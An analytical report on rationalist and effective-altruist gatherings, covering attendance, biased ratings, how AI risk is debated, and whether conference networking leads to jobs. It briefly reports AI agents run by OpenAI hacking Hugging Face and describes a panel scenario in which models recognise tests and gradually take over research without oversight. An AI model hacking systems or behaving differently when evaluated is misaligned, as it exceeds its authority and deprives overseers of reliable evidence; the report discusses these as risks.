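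At dinner in 2026, nomagicpill saw employees of leading AI companies sitting with cinematographers and the founders of hedge funds and start-ups. Later, students and teachers talked outside in the cold, wrapped in blankets. nomagicpill talked about the long hours inside an AI company, whether American companies are right to aim straight for AGI, Chinese electric cars, cryonics, and why Salt Lake City has so many trampolines. One session argued that electing the New York politician Alex Bores would help AI go well, and nomagicpill gave Bores's campaign $500.

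nomagicpill wrote that a weekend at Lighthaven leaves some guests feeling that they aren't doing enough with their lives, though nomagicpill felt more motivated than envious. At the 2025 festival, nomagicpill swapped phone numbers with several people but made no lasting friends.

Guests have asked for similar changes each year. In 2024 they complained that the event was crowded and that it was hard to find people for one-on-one conversations. They also wanted gaps between sessions, a schedule that worked on a phone, and a better list of names and faces. Lightcone said it expected to improve the crowding and the one-on-ones, but warned that another complaint, too many interesting things happening at once, would only get worse.

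The last renovated building opened in time for the 2025 festival, and the scheduling app gained profiles and messaging. But attendance rose by about half, and a guest who came both years found the campus fuller. The courtyard and one of the main buildings were uncomfortably packed, while other spaces were mostly empty. The organisers set aside an hour that Sunday for silence, which staff enforced with spray bottles. Suggestions for 2026 included name badges with a code that opens the wearer's profile, and a group rate at a nearby hotel. One attendee, nomagicpill, still found many rooms packed that year.

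### Who comes

Lightcone reports that half of the guests at LessOnline in 2024 came from California, which is the best figure on who attends. LessWrong's readers are much more spread out, so the festival heavily overrepresents Californians in the community.

Lightcone's summary doesn't break the guests down by age, sex or occupation. The closest substitute for data on age and sex is the 2023 LessWrong survey, whose respondents were mostly young and mostly male. One guest estimated that 80% to 90% of the people at LessOnline in 2024 were men. The same guest saw noticeably more women in 2025, which others attributed to men bringing their partners.

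Aaronson, a middle-aged professor, describes the core of the community as people in their twenties, but many of them now have families, and the toddlers running around the campus were a highlight of his weekend. EA Global, by contrast, does not admit anyone under 18.

There are only guesses about what guests do for a living. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), a biologist with a new Harvard doctorate estimated that 80% of the guests worked in software and that 80% of those worked on AI, which would be 64% of all guests. The biologist had not seen the attendee survey and may well have overestimated after a weekend of talking about AI. Even if the true share were half as large, about a third of the guests would work on AI, some making AI systems more powerful and others working on safety.

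### What a score of nine out of ten leaves out

Guests rate these weekends very highly. The first Manifest had a median score of 10 out of 10. In 2024, LessOnline averaged 8.7, and the average answer to "would you recommend to a friend" at Manifest was 9.0. These figures aren't quite comparable, partly because a median of 10 means only that at least half of respondents gave full marks, and the rest could have given any score.

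All of the scores come from people who had heard of the event, could afford it, expected to like it, went, and then filled in a form. More than four in ten guests at LessOnline in 2025 skipped that last step. The earlier steps matter more, because organisers cannot know how many people considered coming and decided against it.

A festival's average rating can rise because unhappy guests stop coming. If 450 guests rate it 9 and 50 rate it 5, the average is 8.6. If those 50 stay home the next year and nothing else changes, the average rises to 9.0, although nobody enjoys the festival more than before.

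Manifest's feedback may have missed people who stayed away because of the guests. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank commented under Chen's post that the event should have been ideal for someone in that line of work. The forecaster stayed away because of guests with "edgy" opinions, so had no feedback form to fill in. Neither this comment nor the 9.0 feedback rating shows how many others made the same choice.

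On a feedback form after the first LessOnline, 75% said they would come again, 23% said maybe and 2% said no. When Lightcone emailed guests about the second festival, 50 bought tickets before its website was up. These purchases are good evidence, and better than the form answers, that many guests enjoyed themselves, but they cover only people who had already attended.

Some people who stay away might have enjoyed the weekend. One guest in 2024 bought a ticket at the last minute, mainly because the campus was close to home. The publicity had given this guest the impression that anyone who didn't post often on LessWrong would feel out of place. "But then it was great!" the guest said. Others who got the same impression and lived further away may have stayed at home. To find out whether they did, the organisers would have to survey people who turned down an invitation or looked at the ticket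 page and left.

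## How AI risk is discussed at these events

When discussing AI at these events, attendees put percentages on catastrophes, offer one another bets, and weigh arguments without asking who gains from them, which can puzzle newcomers. At The Curve, they also say a lot on condition that nobody names them as the source.

### Putting a number on doom

People in AI safety often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Giving a number helps them notice when they disagree, since two attendees may both call extinction a real possibility when one means 2% and the other 60%.

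Estimating each step separately can also help people find where they disagree. Suppose one guest gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, a 50% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 25% chance that losing control would end in extinction. Multiplying these gives 10%. A friend who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 75% gets 30%. They can then discuss what happens after people lose control, rather than when AGI will arrive.

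A stated probability of "doom" can be hard to interpret. The word can mean that everyone dies or that people permanently lose power to machines, and the question often has no deadline, so two people who both say 20% may hold quite different views. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past days, but nobody can check estimates of AI takeover this way because there are no past cases, so the difference between 15% and 20% may reflect little more than mood.

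### Betting, including on the end of the world

An offer to bet tests whether people believe their own probability estimates. Suppose Ann thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening and Bob thinks it has a 30% chance. Bob sells Ann a contract for $50 that pays $100 if the event happens. Ann expects to collect 0.7 × $100 = $70, a gain of $20. Bob keeps the $50 and expects to pay out 0.3 × $100 = $30, also a gain of $20. At least one of them is wrong, because the bet only moves money between them. If the true chance is 60%, Ann gains $10 on average and Bob loses $10.

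Onlookers can also use the result to judge whom to trust. Ann gave the event 70/30 times the probability that Bob did, so if it happens, Bayes' theorem implies that someone who had trusted them equally should now favour her judgement by 7 to 3. That is weak evidence, but if she won three such bets in a row on unrelated questions, the odds would be about 13 to 1.

Bets work badly when the bettors can bring about the result. At the first Manifest, in 2023, guests could bet on whether there would be an orgy at the festival. According to *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference*, the odds reached 47% on the second day and rose to 100% on the third because an orgy had taken place.

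Bets on human extinction pose a different problem, because anyone who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first, so that Yudkowsky could spend the money before any extinction. Caplan gave him $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

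If Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction by 2030 at *p*, he expected to repay $200 × (1 − *p*), which is $160 if *p* is 20% and $100 if *p* is 50%. If he valued a dollar in 2017 the same as a dollar in 2030, the bet was attractive only if he thought extinction was more likely than not. If he preferred to have the money early, the bet could be attractive at a lower *p*.

The wager is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than these sums suggest, because an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if everyone died. Doubling $100 over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so even a convinced pessimist would take Caplan's terms only if other lenders charged more. Yudkowsky also had a half-joking motive, which was to have Caplan, who was known for never losing a bet, bet on human survival. Larger wagers of this kind are hard to arrange, since the optimist has to trust the pessimist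 to have the money many years later.

### Arguments without names

Decoupling means judging a claim apart from who makes it and what it might be used for. The term comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich's work on reasoning. If an employee of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, a guest who decouples asks whether the argument is sound, while another listener may first ask whether the company benefits from making its product sound powerful. Decoupling is useful in a community that took up AI risk when most people thought the idea ridiculous, because it helps people consider strange claims. Manifest's organisers have also relied on it to defend their choice of speakers.

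Discussion of AI risk works less well when the evidence is secret. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a paper about AI systems researching and training their own successors, discusses a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version, supposedly because it might help competitors.

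Salvaggio points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A strict decoupler would reply that neither fact makes the estimate wrong. But readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust the people who can, and those people's interests are relevant to that decision. Decoupling suits testimony much less than it suits an argument laid out in full, and much of what AI company staff tell other guests is testimony about what they have seen at work.

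The Chatham House Rule makes it easier for attendees to criticize their employers' safety plans, because others may not reveal who said what. Golden Gate Institute for AI says the sessions it holds under the rule let speakers "go beyond their public positions".

Google used anonymity for a similar purpose. In *Prediction markets covered in the NYT podcast Hard Fork*, the journalist Kevin Roose describes an internal market where employees bet a play currency on questions such as whether a project would launch on time. Roose says the anonymity let managers learn what employees really thought. A market also records prices and results, so people can check later how good the forecasts were, while a remark under the Chatham House Rule usually leaves no such record.

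People who didn't attend also can't tell whether three alarming remarks came from three speakers or one, or what any speaker stood to gain. The conference posts videos of some sessions, but a reader who commented on *Bending the Curve*, a post about the 2025 event, had searched for recordings of earlier conferences and found none.

### The Curve, October 2026

The third Curve conference was invitation-only, but people could apply for an invitation. Individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200 depending on the date, with discounts for people who couldn't afford them. Journalists went through the same selection as everyone else and wore press badges by default.

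Besides Anthropic's chief science officer, the advertised lineup included Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. It also included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a campaigner from a parents' group, and the science fiction writers Ada Palmer and Ken Liu. Golden Gate Institute for AI also advertised Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser. The lineup had two members of the House of Representatives, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. Ro Khanna, whose district covers Silicon Valley, also took part in a session.

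Pariser found the guests outwardly chatty and warm, but with an underlying fear "bordering on panic." Earlier that year, AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The leader of one AI company said the incident had made him substantially more worried that the companies would lose control of their systems. An employee of another AI company compared the moment to December 2019, when COVID-19 was spreading elsewhere and few people knew what to make of it.

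A panel on recursive self-improvement opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in the year, AI agents write most of the code while people design the experiments. By the middle of the year, agents run most of the experiments and people read summaries. By the end, agents set the research agenda and do a growing share of the safety work. Tests of the models are no longer reliable by then, because the models recognise them. At no point does anyone make a single decision to hand over control. Most of the people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timetable and thought recursive self-improvement would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.

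Another panel assumed that companies would have deployed "clearly superhuman capabilities" by the third quarter of 2027. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious. She described a "minimum viable superintelligence", an AI that can handle text, images and sound, work alone for long periods and keep learning. It might still be unable to braid a child's hair, but it would be much better than people at many other things and could delegate to copies of itself. Toner thought building one would require no extraordinary breakthrough and might take five to ten years, which she suggested now counts as a long timeline.

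These forecasts are less precise than they sound, since none of the dates came with a probability. A scenario that opens a panel gives people something to discuss, and its author may not think it the most likely course of events. Part of the 2027 scenario had also already happened. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The next step to watch for is agents running most of the experiments. METR's estimate, published a month after the conference, supports the view that AI is speeding up AI research, but doubling the pace is still much less than having agents set the agenda.

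The short timelines made slowing down a practical question. More than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, a smaller request than an immediate halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for some kind of speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Three days before the conference, Khanna's plan for a bill that included a temporary ban on "recursive AI" was in the news (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026).

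In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported hearing several speakers say that it might be necessary to limit how intelligent AI systems may become. Depending on where it was set, such a limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The speakers gave few details, so Newton suggested possible methods: restricting the use of the best models for AI research, capping the computing power a system can use or the number of copies it can run, or forbidding companies to release models above a certain level of ability.

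No company or country can impose such a limit alone, the means of enforcing one don't exist yet, and Newton writes that the US government actively opposes restrictions of this kind. Easier measures include placing outside evaluators inside the companies and changing competition law so that rivals can cooperate on safety. The speakers seemed to think no proposal so far was enough, including an accord that AI company leaders had signed with the president that week.

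Newton couldn't name these speakers because of the Chatham House Rule, so it is hard to judge how significant their remarks were. It would be remarkable for executives racing to build superhuman AI to say they might accept a ban on it, but not for campaigners who have wanted one for years.

The two reporters weren't complete outsiders either. The conference listed Newton as a speaker, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Pariser wrote a guest post for a blog run by Steve Newman, who gave the opening remarks for the Golden Gate Institute. Pariser also warned readers that he had seen only a small part of the event. But their accounts agree about the mood and the main subject, and neither makes the conference look especially reassuring.

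### Manifest, June 2026

Forecasters at Manifest that June worried instead that sports betting had taken over prediction markets. WIRED reported in its headline that they had got what they wanted and were unhappy about it.

At earlier festivals, the complaint was that too few people cared about prediction markets. Economist Writing Every Day's *Woodstock for Nerds* reports that Robin Hanson said the field's biggest question was why demand for them was so low. In 2024, James Grugett of Manifold joked about articles saying that prediction markets would never grow. "That's how you know we're on to something," he told the audience, according to Manifold's *The Future of Prediction Markets*.

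Monthly trading on the markets then grew from millions of dollars to billions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, called the result mostly "degenerate gambling" and put sport at 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. Polymarket also had a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. The head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, writing later in Asterisk (2026), put sport at roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at more than 80% on Polymarket.

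One hope was that gamblers' money would make the useful markets more accurate. To test this, the head of FutureSearch sorted about 194,000 markets and kept 6,797 that might help somebody make a decision. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, roughly a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, the amount of trading had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Overall, the useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and have not improved since.

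Prediction markets have done particularly badly on AI questions. Asterisk counts dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in total trading, and judges them too poor to guide decisions. Kalshi, for example, lets people bet on which AI will be best this week and settles the bets using a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. A policymaker deciding whether to slow AI development would learn almost nothing from the result.

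The head of FutureSearch has a commercial reason to criticize prediction markets, since he or she sells AI forecasts and argues that chatbots may serve the public better. But the figures on sport broadly agree with those of Alexander, who had spent years promoting prediction markets. Alexander has also raised the possibility that the markets' real use will turn out to be preparing the way for AI forecasters.

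### A room for the doubters

In September 2026 Lighthaven hosted a public meeting for people afraid that AI would kill them. The artist Cassie Thornton went because her evening plans had fallen through and a friend suggested it as "anthropology". Her account in *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) is openly mocking and dwells on the guests' soft hands, the astroturf and an espresso machine worth up to $16,000.

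The moderator told the audience they numbered 500. Thornton estimated about 70, later falling to 30. The panel included a researcher from Redwood, an AI safety group, who had helped uncover what happened at Hugging Face. To Thornton, he sounded like a parent secretly amused by a naughty child. People laughed when a woman in the audience admitted she didn't know the whole story of the incident. Posters advertised a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to City Hall to ask for a pause in AI development.

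The moderator asked everyone who doubted that AI threatened human existence to raise a hand. Thornton's friend did, and she copied him to blend in. One of the panellists then led the doubters to another room. Thornton saw this as a way to get rid of them: "take the skeptics OUT, don't let them complicate the plot!"

The organisers may have had a kinder reason for grouping the doubters together. Lighthaven's regulars think small groups have better conversations than crowds do, and the organisers gave the doubters a panellist to argue with. For someone with a specific objection, that is probably better than one turn at the microphone. But the rest of the audience lost the chance to hear the objections. If the organisers had wanted everyone to think harder, they could have split the doubters among the other groups.

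Thornton does the opposite of decoupling by paying more attention to the speakers' manner, money and attachment to AI than to their reasons for thinking it dangerous. Her article therefore gives readers little help in deciding whether the speakers are right. It does contain one question the panel could usefully have discussed: what would change if people stopped talking about AI as though it were a person?

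### Whether the room makes the forecast

If many guests at The Curve predict upheaval in 2027, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they read the same essays, know the same people and may have persuaded one another. When *n* people each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) people with independent errors. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the average of 300 guests only as accurate as that of about ten independent people, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to two. Nobody has measured the correlation at these events.

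Guests at The Curve agree on some things before they arrive. The organisers say their guests share, among other things, the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology. Few people who think AI will be an ordinary invention are therefore likely to attend, however widely the guests differ on policy. Some guests also return: Toner and Bengio are in the 2026 lineup and in the list of guests in *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025).

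The location may add to the effect. Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future*, written after the 2025 conference, describes visitors to the Bay Area feeling that they have been missing something profound that happens only there. Visitors who feel this way are probably more inclined to adopt the local forecasts than to question them.

The guests didn't all agree, though. Toner's forecast of five to ten years is very different from a panel's one year, and it calls for different policies. The programme also included Tyler Cowen, an economist who has long been sceptical of arguments that AI will destroy humanity. Dissent also comes from outside these circles. Five days before the conference, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a case against the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly race ahead. He wrote it at the urging of the blogger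 Noah Smith, a guest at Manifest in 2025, after a long private argument between the two. People can also agree because they have seen the same good evidence, and staff at AI companies do see things that the public doesn't.

Rationalists also reply that people who state odds will find out when they are wrong. A group can share a feeling of dread for decades, but if it gives a 70% chance to something happening by next September, it will have to face the result. This is an advantage over most political argument, where hardly anyone gives a number or a date.

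Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't help much with extinction itself. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2030 and another gives 2%. They have then given survival probabilities of 80% and 98%, so if humanity survives, the result favours the second forecast by a factor of only 98/80, or about 1.2. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. The useful tests are forecasts of earlier steps, such as when AI agents will run most of the experiments at a leading company.

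Those tests work only if someone writes down the forecast, the deadline and the criteria for deciding who was right. Discussions at The Curve often lacked at least one of these, and the Chatham House Rule makes it harder to follow up with speakers afterwards. The organisers could fix much of this and still keep the rule if they asked every guest for anonymous odds on a dozen clearly worded questions, on arrival and again on leaving. They could then publish both sets and score them a year later. Comparing the two sets would also show how far the guests' forecasts had converged over the weekend.

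## Whether meeting people there leads to jobs and grants

Many guests at these events also hope to find a job, a collaborator or a grant. In the usual account, two people have a useful conversation, one of them follows up, and some months later the other recommends them for a fellowship, a job or funding. There are documented cases of each step, but it is much less clear how often the whole sequence happens. The rationalist festivals publish little about what their guests go on to do, so this section again uses EA conferences as a proxy.

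### From a conversation to a job

Ali (2025) describes the early steps in unusual detail. Ali, a software engineer, wanted to attend EA Global in New York that October to meet people working on AI risk, but the conference couldn't pay for travel. Austin Chen approved a $500 grant through Manifund, which bought a return ticket on an overnight bus from Toronto. Ali arranged more than 40 meetings before leaving and had 47 in total over the three days.

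Ali talked to a researcher on the Friday about whether language models act on the preferences they state, then ran an experiment that evening and drafted a write-up. Ali also encouraged two junior researchers to apply to ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, introduced an undergraduate to policy mentors, and helped a student practise for a hedge fund interview, which the student later said had gone well. Ali's list of outcomes doesn't include a job or fellowship for Ali. Ali compiled it for the trip's funders, so it probably leaves out the dull meetings.

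Some people have found jobs through conversations at events. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes several career histories, including Max Nadeau's. In 2022, while a student, he went to a small workshop in the Bay Area and talked to someone who offered him work as a teaching assistant on a machine learning course at Redwood Research. He had three weeks to learn the material, and he stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. The teaching led to an internship, during which he got to know the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra. She had offered him a job by the time he graduated.

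Adam Kaufman met the head of Redwood, Buck Shlegeris, at a retreat for students and talked to him in a hot tub. He then did the MATS fellowship at Redwood and now works there. Kaufman thinks he probably wouldn't have the job without that conversation.

Rachel Weinberg's career is the only one of these that involved the festivals. At the same workshop series Nadeau attended, she met the person who later led Future Forum, and she helped run it. She then organised Manifest in 2024, founded The Curve, and moved to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. She credits Chen with giving her the confidence to risk starting The Curve. But she advanced by running events, which very few guests do.

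Bergal acknowledges that the histories are cherry-picked, and also has a stake in the question as a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds programmes like these, including The Curve. Most of the decisive meetings took place at small retreats and workshops for people already interested in AI safety. A student at a retreat with a few dozen people is much more likely to have a long talk with a future employer than a student at a festival with 600 guests.

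A job can also come years after the meeting that led to it. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), Angelina Li recalls volunteering at the Boston conference in 2017. The director of events wrote down Li's name as someone who had done well, and five years later asked if Li would consider joining the team. Li joined and still works at the Centre.

### What is known about the festivals

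Manifest's organisers advertised the 2026 festival by saying that guests "find jobs, form new collaborations, and even switch industries". They also held a free career fair on the opening night, with sponsors who were hiring. The fair makes their claim plausible, but nobody seems to have published a count of the hires. At LessOnline in 2025, nomagicpill noticed a handful of people displaying something to show that they wanted a new job, and thought there were few better places to do it, but didn't report whether any of them found one.

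Manifest has led to other conferences. Little more than a day after flying in, a guest named Ben S. had a plan to bring something like it to the East Coast. *Manifest x DC After Action Report* describes the conference series that resulted. Its author, who helped Ben, also partly credits Manifest's "Gazebo of Schemes" for four or five conference talks, one relationship and at least one lawsuit.

EA Global is only roughly comparable to these events. It probably produces more professional contacts per person than a festival of unplanned conversations, because it selects its attendees and they book meetings in advance. But it also covers farmed animals and global health, so many of those contacts are unrelated to AI. A guest at Lighthaven may make fewer contacts but is more likely to have dinner next to someone from a leading AI company. The comparison works best for The Curve, which also selects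 its guests, and worst for LessOnline.

### Counting connections

The Centre for Effective Altruism judges its conferences largely by how many "connections" people make, meaning new acquaintances they would feel comfortable asking for a favour later. Organisers ask attendees how many they made and multiply the average by attendance. The Centre reports more than 155,000 connections at EA Global since 2018 from over 18,000 attendances, or between eight and nine per attendance.

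Herbert (2026), in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, reports that the December 2025 conference cost €387 per attendee and that its 517 attendees reported an average of 10 connections each. That works out to about €39 per connection. A similar conference in Utrecht the year before cost €586 per attendee and also produced an average of 10 connections, or about €59 per connection. Most of the improvement came from spreading the fixed costs over more people. EA Global costs more. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) gives a net cost of about $850 per attendee, which would be $85 per connection if attendees there also averaged 10.

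These prices assume that people who ignored the survey made as many connections as those who answered it. In Amsterdam only 159 people, 31% of those attending, returned the form. The result depends heavily on what the other 358 did:

| Connections made by people who didn't answer | Total connections | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each, the same as respondents | 5,170 | €39 |
| 5 each | 3,380 | €59 |
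| None | 1,590 | €126 |

The case in the last row is very unlikely. EA Global's organisers got answers from 74% of the people who came in person to their 2021 London conference. Those who replied early, without reminders or the offer of a free book, reported no more connections than those who replied late. This suggests that keen respondents don't inflate the average by much, at least when most people respond.

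The total can also count each pair twice, because two attendees who meet may each list the other. If all the connections in Amsterdam were mutual, there were 2,585 new pairs, at €77 a pair. The count also depends on how the question is worded. Wache asked participants in a retreat for people in AI safety how many more people working in the field they would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour of about 30 minutes. The average was 6.7, which is lower than Amsterdam's 10, but the question was narrower and a retreat has fewer people to meet.

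The price has omissions that matter more than these adjustments. It excludes what attendees spent on travel and the value of their weekend. It also counts a meeting between two students the same as a meeting between a student and a future employer. Suppose 100 experienced people each have time for 20 meetings with newcomers. If 400 newcomers come, they get five such meetings each. If 800 come, they get two and a half each, but the newcomers also meet one another, so total connections rise and the cost per connection falls. The conference then looks more efficient, although each newcomer is less likely to meet somebody who can hire them.

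One regular attendee made roughly this objection after the 2021 London conference, and added that connections at such events tend to be "a bit fake". The organisers largely agreed with the criticism of the measure. They replied that about 80% of attendees had reported making an important professional connection, such as a possible employer or funder, and that this share had stayed steady as the conference grew. They also said they were working on a way to count only connections that caused something good.

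The price also doesn't account for meetings that would have happened anyway. Amsterdam's organisers did have an estimate that made this correction for donations. At the conference, 57 people pledged to give part of their income to charity, some of them for a trial period. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, expected them to give about $2.9 million over their lifetimes, but only $436,000 of it, or 15%, because of the pledge. If the same fraction applied to connections, each additional one would have cost about €260. There is no particular reason to think it does, but the example shows how much this correction can shrink a conference's results.

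### The Australian study

Organisers of EAGxAustralia, held in Melbourne in September 2023, made the most serious attempt to measure what a conference changes. They thought that asking people how much they had benefited would encourage flattering answers, so they asked about recent behaviour and current opinions without mentioning the conference. They surveyed attendees in the weeks before the conference and again about six months later. They put the same questions to people who hadn't attended, most of them from mailing lists and Facebook groups.

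The survey had 21 questions, 20 of them with numerical answers. They covered how many EA events people had attended, how many people in the community they knew well enough to ask for a favour, how much they had given, how they ranked causes such as AI risk, and when they had last, for example, applied for a grant or a job at an EA organisation. Of the attendees, 65 answered the first survey and 38 answered both. In the comparison group, 69 answered the first and 40 answered both.

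The organisers then compared the change among attendees with the change among non-attendees. If both groups went to one more event than before, for example, the estimated effect of the conference would be zero. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

Only donations showed a statistically significant difference. Attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before, while the comparison group gave 1,263 dollars less. The organisers didn't believe the conference had caused this. Many Australians donate in June, at the end of the tax year, so their gifts fell within the period covered by the first survey but not the second. Without three large donors who appeared to follow this pattern, the difference fell to 341 dollars and was no longer significant. Both groups hardly changed on the other measures, and the organisers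 said they could rule out effects of more than about 20% on most of them.

The result for friends is particularly hard to reconcile with the connections measure, because the two questions are almost the same. Before the conference, attendees knew an average of 12.9 people in the community well enough to ask for a favour. If they had then made 10 lasting connections, the number would have risen to about 23. Six months later, it had not changed significantly. Perhaps Australian attendees made fewer connections than people elsewhere, or perhaps people who seem approachable just after a conference seem less so months later. The Centre's events team, which wants its conferences to create connections, found this result interesting but stressed how few people had taken part.

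The sample was small. Survey researchers who commented on the study calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points on the answer scales. A difference that size isn't trivial, since it could mean that a fifth of attendees moved up a whole step, say from last volunteering a few weeks ago to doing so within the past week. To detect it 80% of the time, the organisers would have needed about 200 people in each group.

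The two groups also differed from the start. Attendees had been to an average of 5.7 events in the past six months, while the comparison group had been to 3.1, and attendees had more than twice as many friends in the community. They had also applied for jobs and grants much more recently and given far less money, probably because more of them were students. One critic thought these differences ruled out the comparison altogether. The organisers answered that the groups needn't start at the same level, as long as they would have changed in the same way without the conference. That is correct, but students and established professionals often change differently over six months.

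Another critic argued that the study couldn't have found an effect even if there was a large one. Most people who go to these conferences have been involved for some time. If each conference restores enthusiasm that has faded since the last, surveys before and after will show no change, however useful the conferences are. The organisers replied that in that case attendees should have been more active in the six months after the conference than in the six months before it. This reply works if the benefit fades within months, but if the benefit lasts for years, the lack of change is much less informative.

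The organisers raised the possibility that a conference might have no lasting effect on most people but change the careers of a few, which is the most important problem for measuring its effect on jobs. If one attendee in 10 benefits greatly, a sample of 38 would contain about four such people. The survey questions were also poorly suited to finding them. Someone who gets a job through the conference may stop applying for jobs, which the survey would record as less activity. Benefits can also take years to appear, as with Li, whose job offer came five years after the meeting that led to it.

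The Centre said the study was useful but wouldn't change its view of how the conferences work, because it believes much of their value comes from a few cases. It may be right, but a belief about a few cases is hard to test with a survey of ordinary size. The study is evidence against the idea that a weekend at a conference makes the typical attendee noticeably more active for the next six months.

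A better test would choose attendees at random. The organisers suggested taking about 60 borderline applicants, admitting half at random and following both halves for six months. A molecular biologist who had attended twice pointed out that borderline applicants may not be the ones who benefit most, and that randomly rejecting strong applicants would be hard on them and on the conference. LessOnline and Manifest don't turn people away, but their organisers could award travel grants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers.

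### What people credit for their careers

Another approach is to ask people already in the field how they got there. In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed about 200 people whom it or its advisers expected to do especially valuable work, mostly on risks to humanity's long-term future. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports that when respondents divided up credit for the largest influences on them, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to specific people they had dealt with directly, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion sites. A few individuals had apparently helped respondents as much as whole organisations had, by giving advice and introductions.

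Respondents were more often negative about rationalist organisations and writing than about others, although some of these had also helped them a lot. The survey probably understates how many people rationalist circles put off, since anyone driven away completely wouldn't have been surveyed. Rose describes the data as mainly about success stories. Most of the influences respondents reported date from 2015 to 2018, before any of today's festivals existed.

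Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people and asked them to name the four things that had mattered most to their careers. Bergal reports that 25% named a university group, 20% the careers charity 80,000 Hours, 12% an EA Global or EAGx conference, 11% Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and 5% Lightcone, mostly for LessWrong. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, so they are not evidence about LessOnline or Manifest. Bergal also warns that Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organisations it funded, and that people may have mentioned those organisations because they knew who was asking.

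The newest EA Survey, from 2024, covers the whole movement rather than people chosen for their promise. When asked what had most helped them have an impact over the past year, 42% of respondents chose personal contact with other effective altruists and 23% chose a conference. Conferences were also the most common source of valuable new acquaintances, chosen by 32%, while under 3% chose LessWrong. But 31% had made no such acquaintance through any of the listed sources, up from 19% in 2022.

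Only 13% of highly engaged respondents had made no valuable new acquaintance, compared with 55% of the less engaged. The survey gives attending EA Global as an example of "considerable engagement", so attendance and engagement overlap by definition. People who already know others in the movement also have more reason to go. The difference therefore doesn't show that going to conferences makes people engaged.

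Data from the MATS fellowship allow a rough comparison between contacts and skills. MATS (2026) published answers from 123 former fellows about how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer. The accompanying commentary says that people named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true if the answers for CV, connections and references are added together. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), found that 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme. Successful and grateful fellows are more likely to answer such surveys. Fellows also had months of working together, while festival guests have a weekend.

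### Why employers hire people they know

Employers in AI safety rely heavily on personal knowledge of candidates. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that the strongest signal was having worked with the candidate, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. This is because senior researchers are scarce and each can supervise only a few juniors, so a bad hire uses up supervision time that the organisation can't replace. Ordinary academic references are little help because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

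Bayes' theorem gives an idea of how much a good reference is worth. Suppose one applicant in 10 would do the job well, which is odds of 1 to 9. If strong applicants are twice as likely as weak ones to have an impressive CV, an impressive CV raises the odds to 2 to 9, a chance of 18%. If strong applicants are eight times as likely to get a glowing report from somebody the employer trusts, that report alone raises the odds to 8 to 9, a chance of 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an employer might spend an hour phoning friends before reading 200 applications.

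A meeting at a festival is much weaker evidence than this. Someone who has talked to a candidate for half an hour can say that the candidate is clever and pleasant, but not whether they finish things. A conversation usually does no more than give someone a chance to show their work, as it did for Nadeau, who still had to learn and teach the course.

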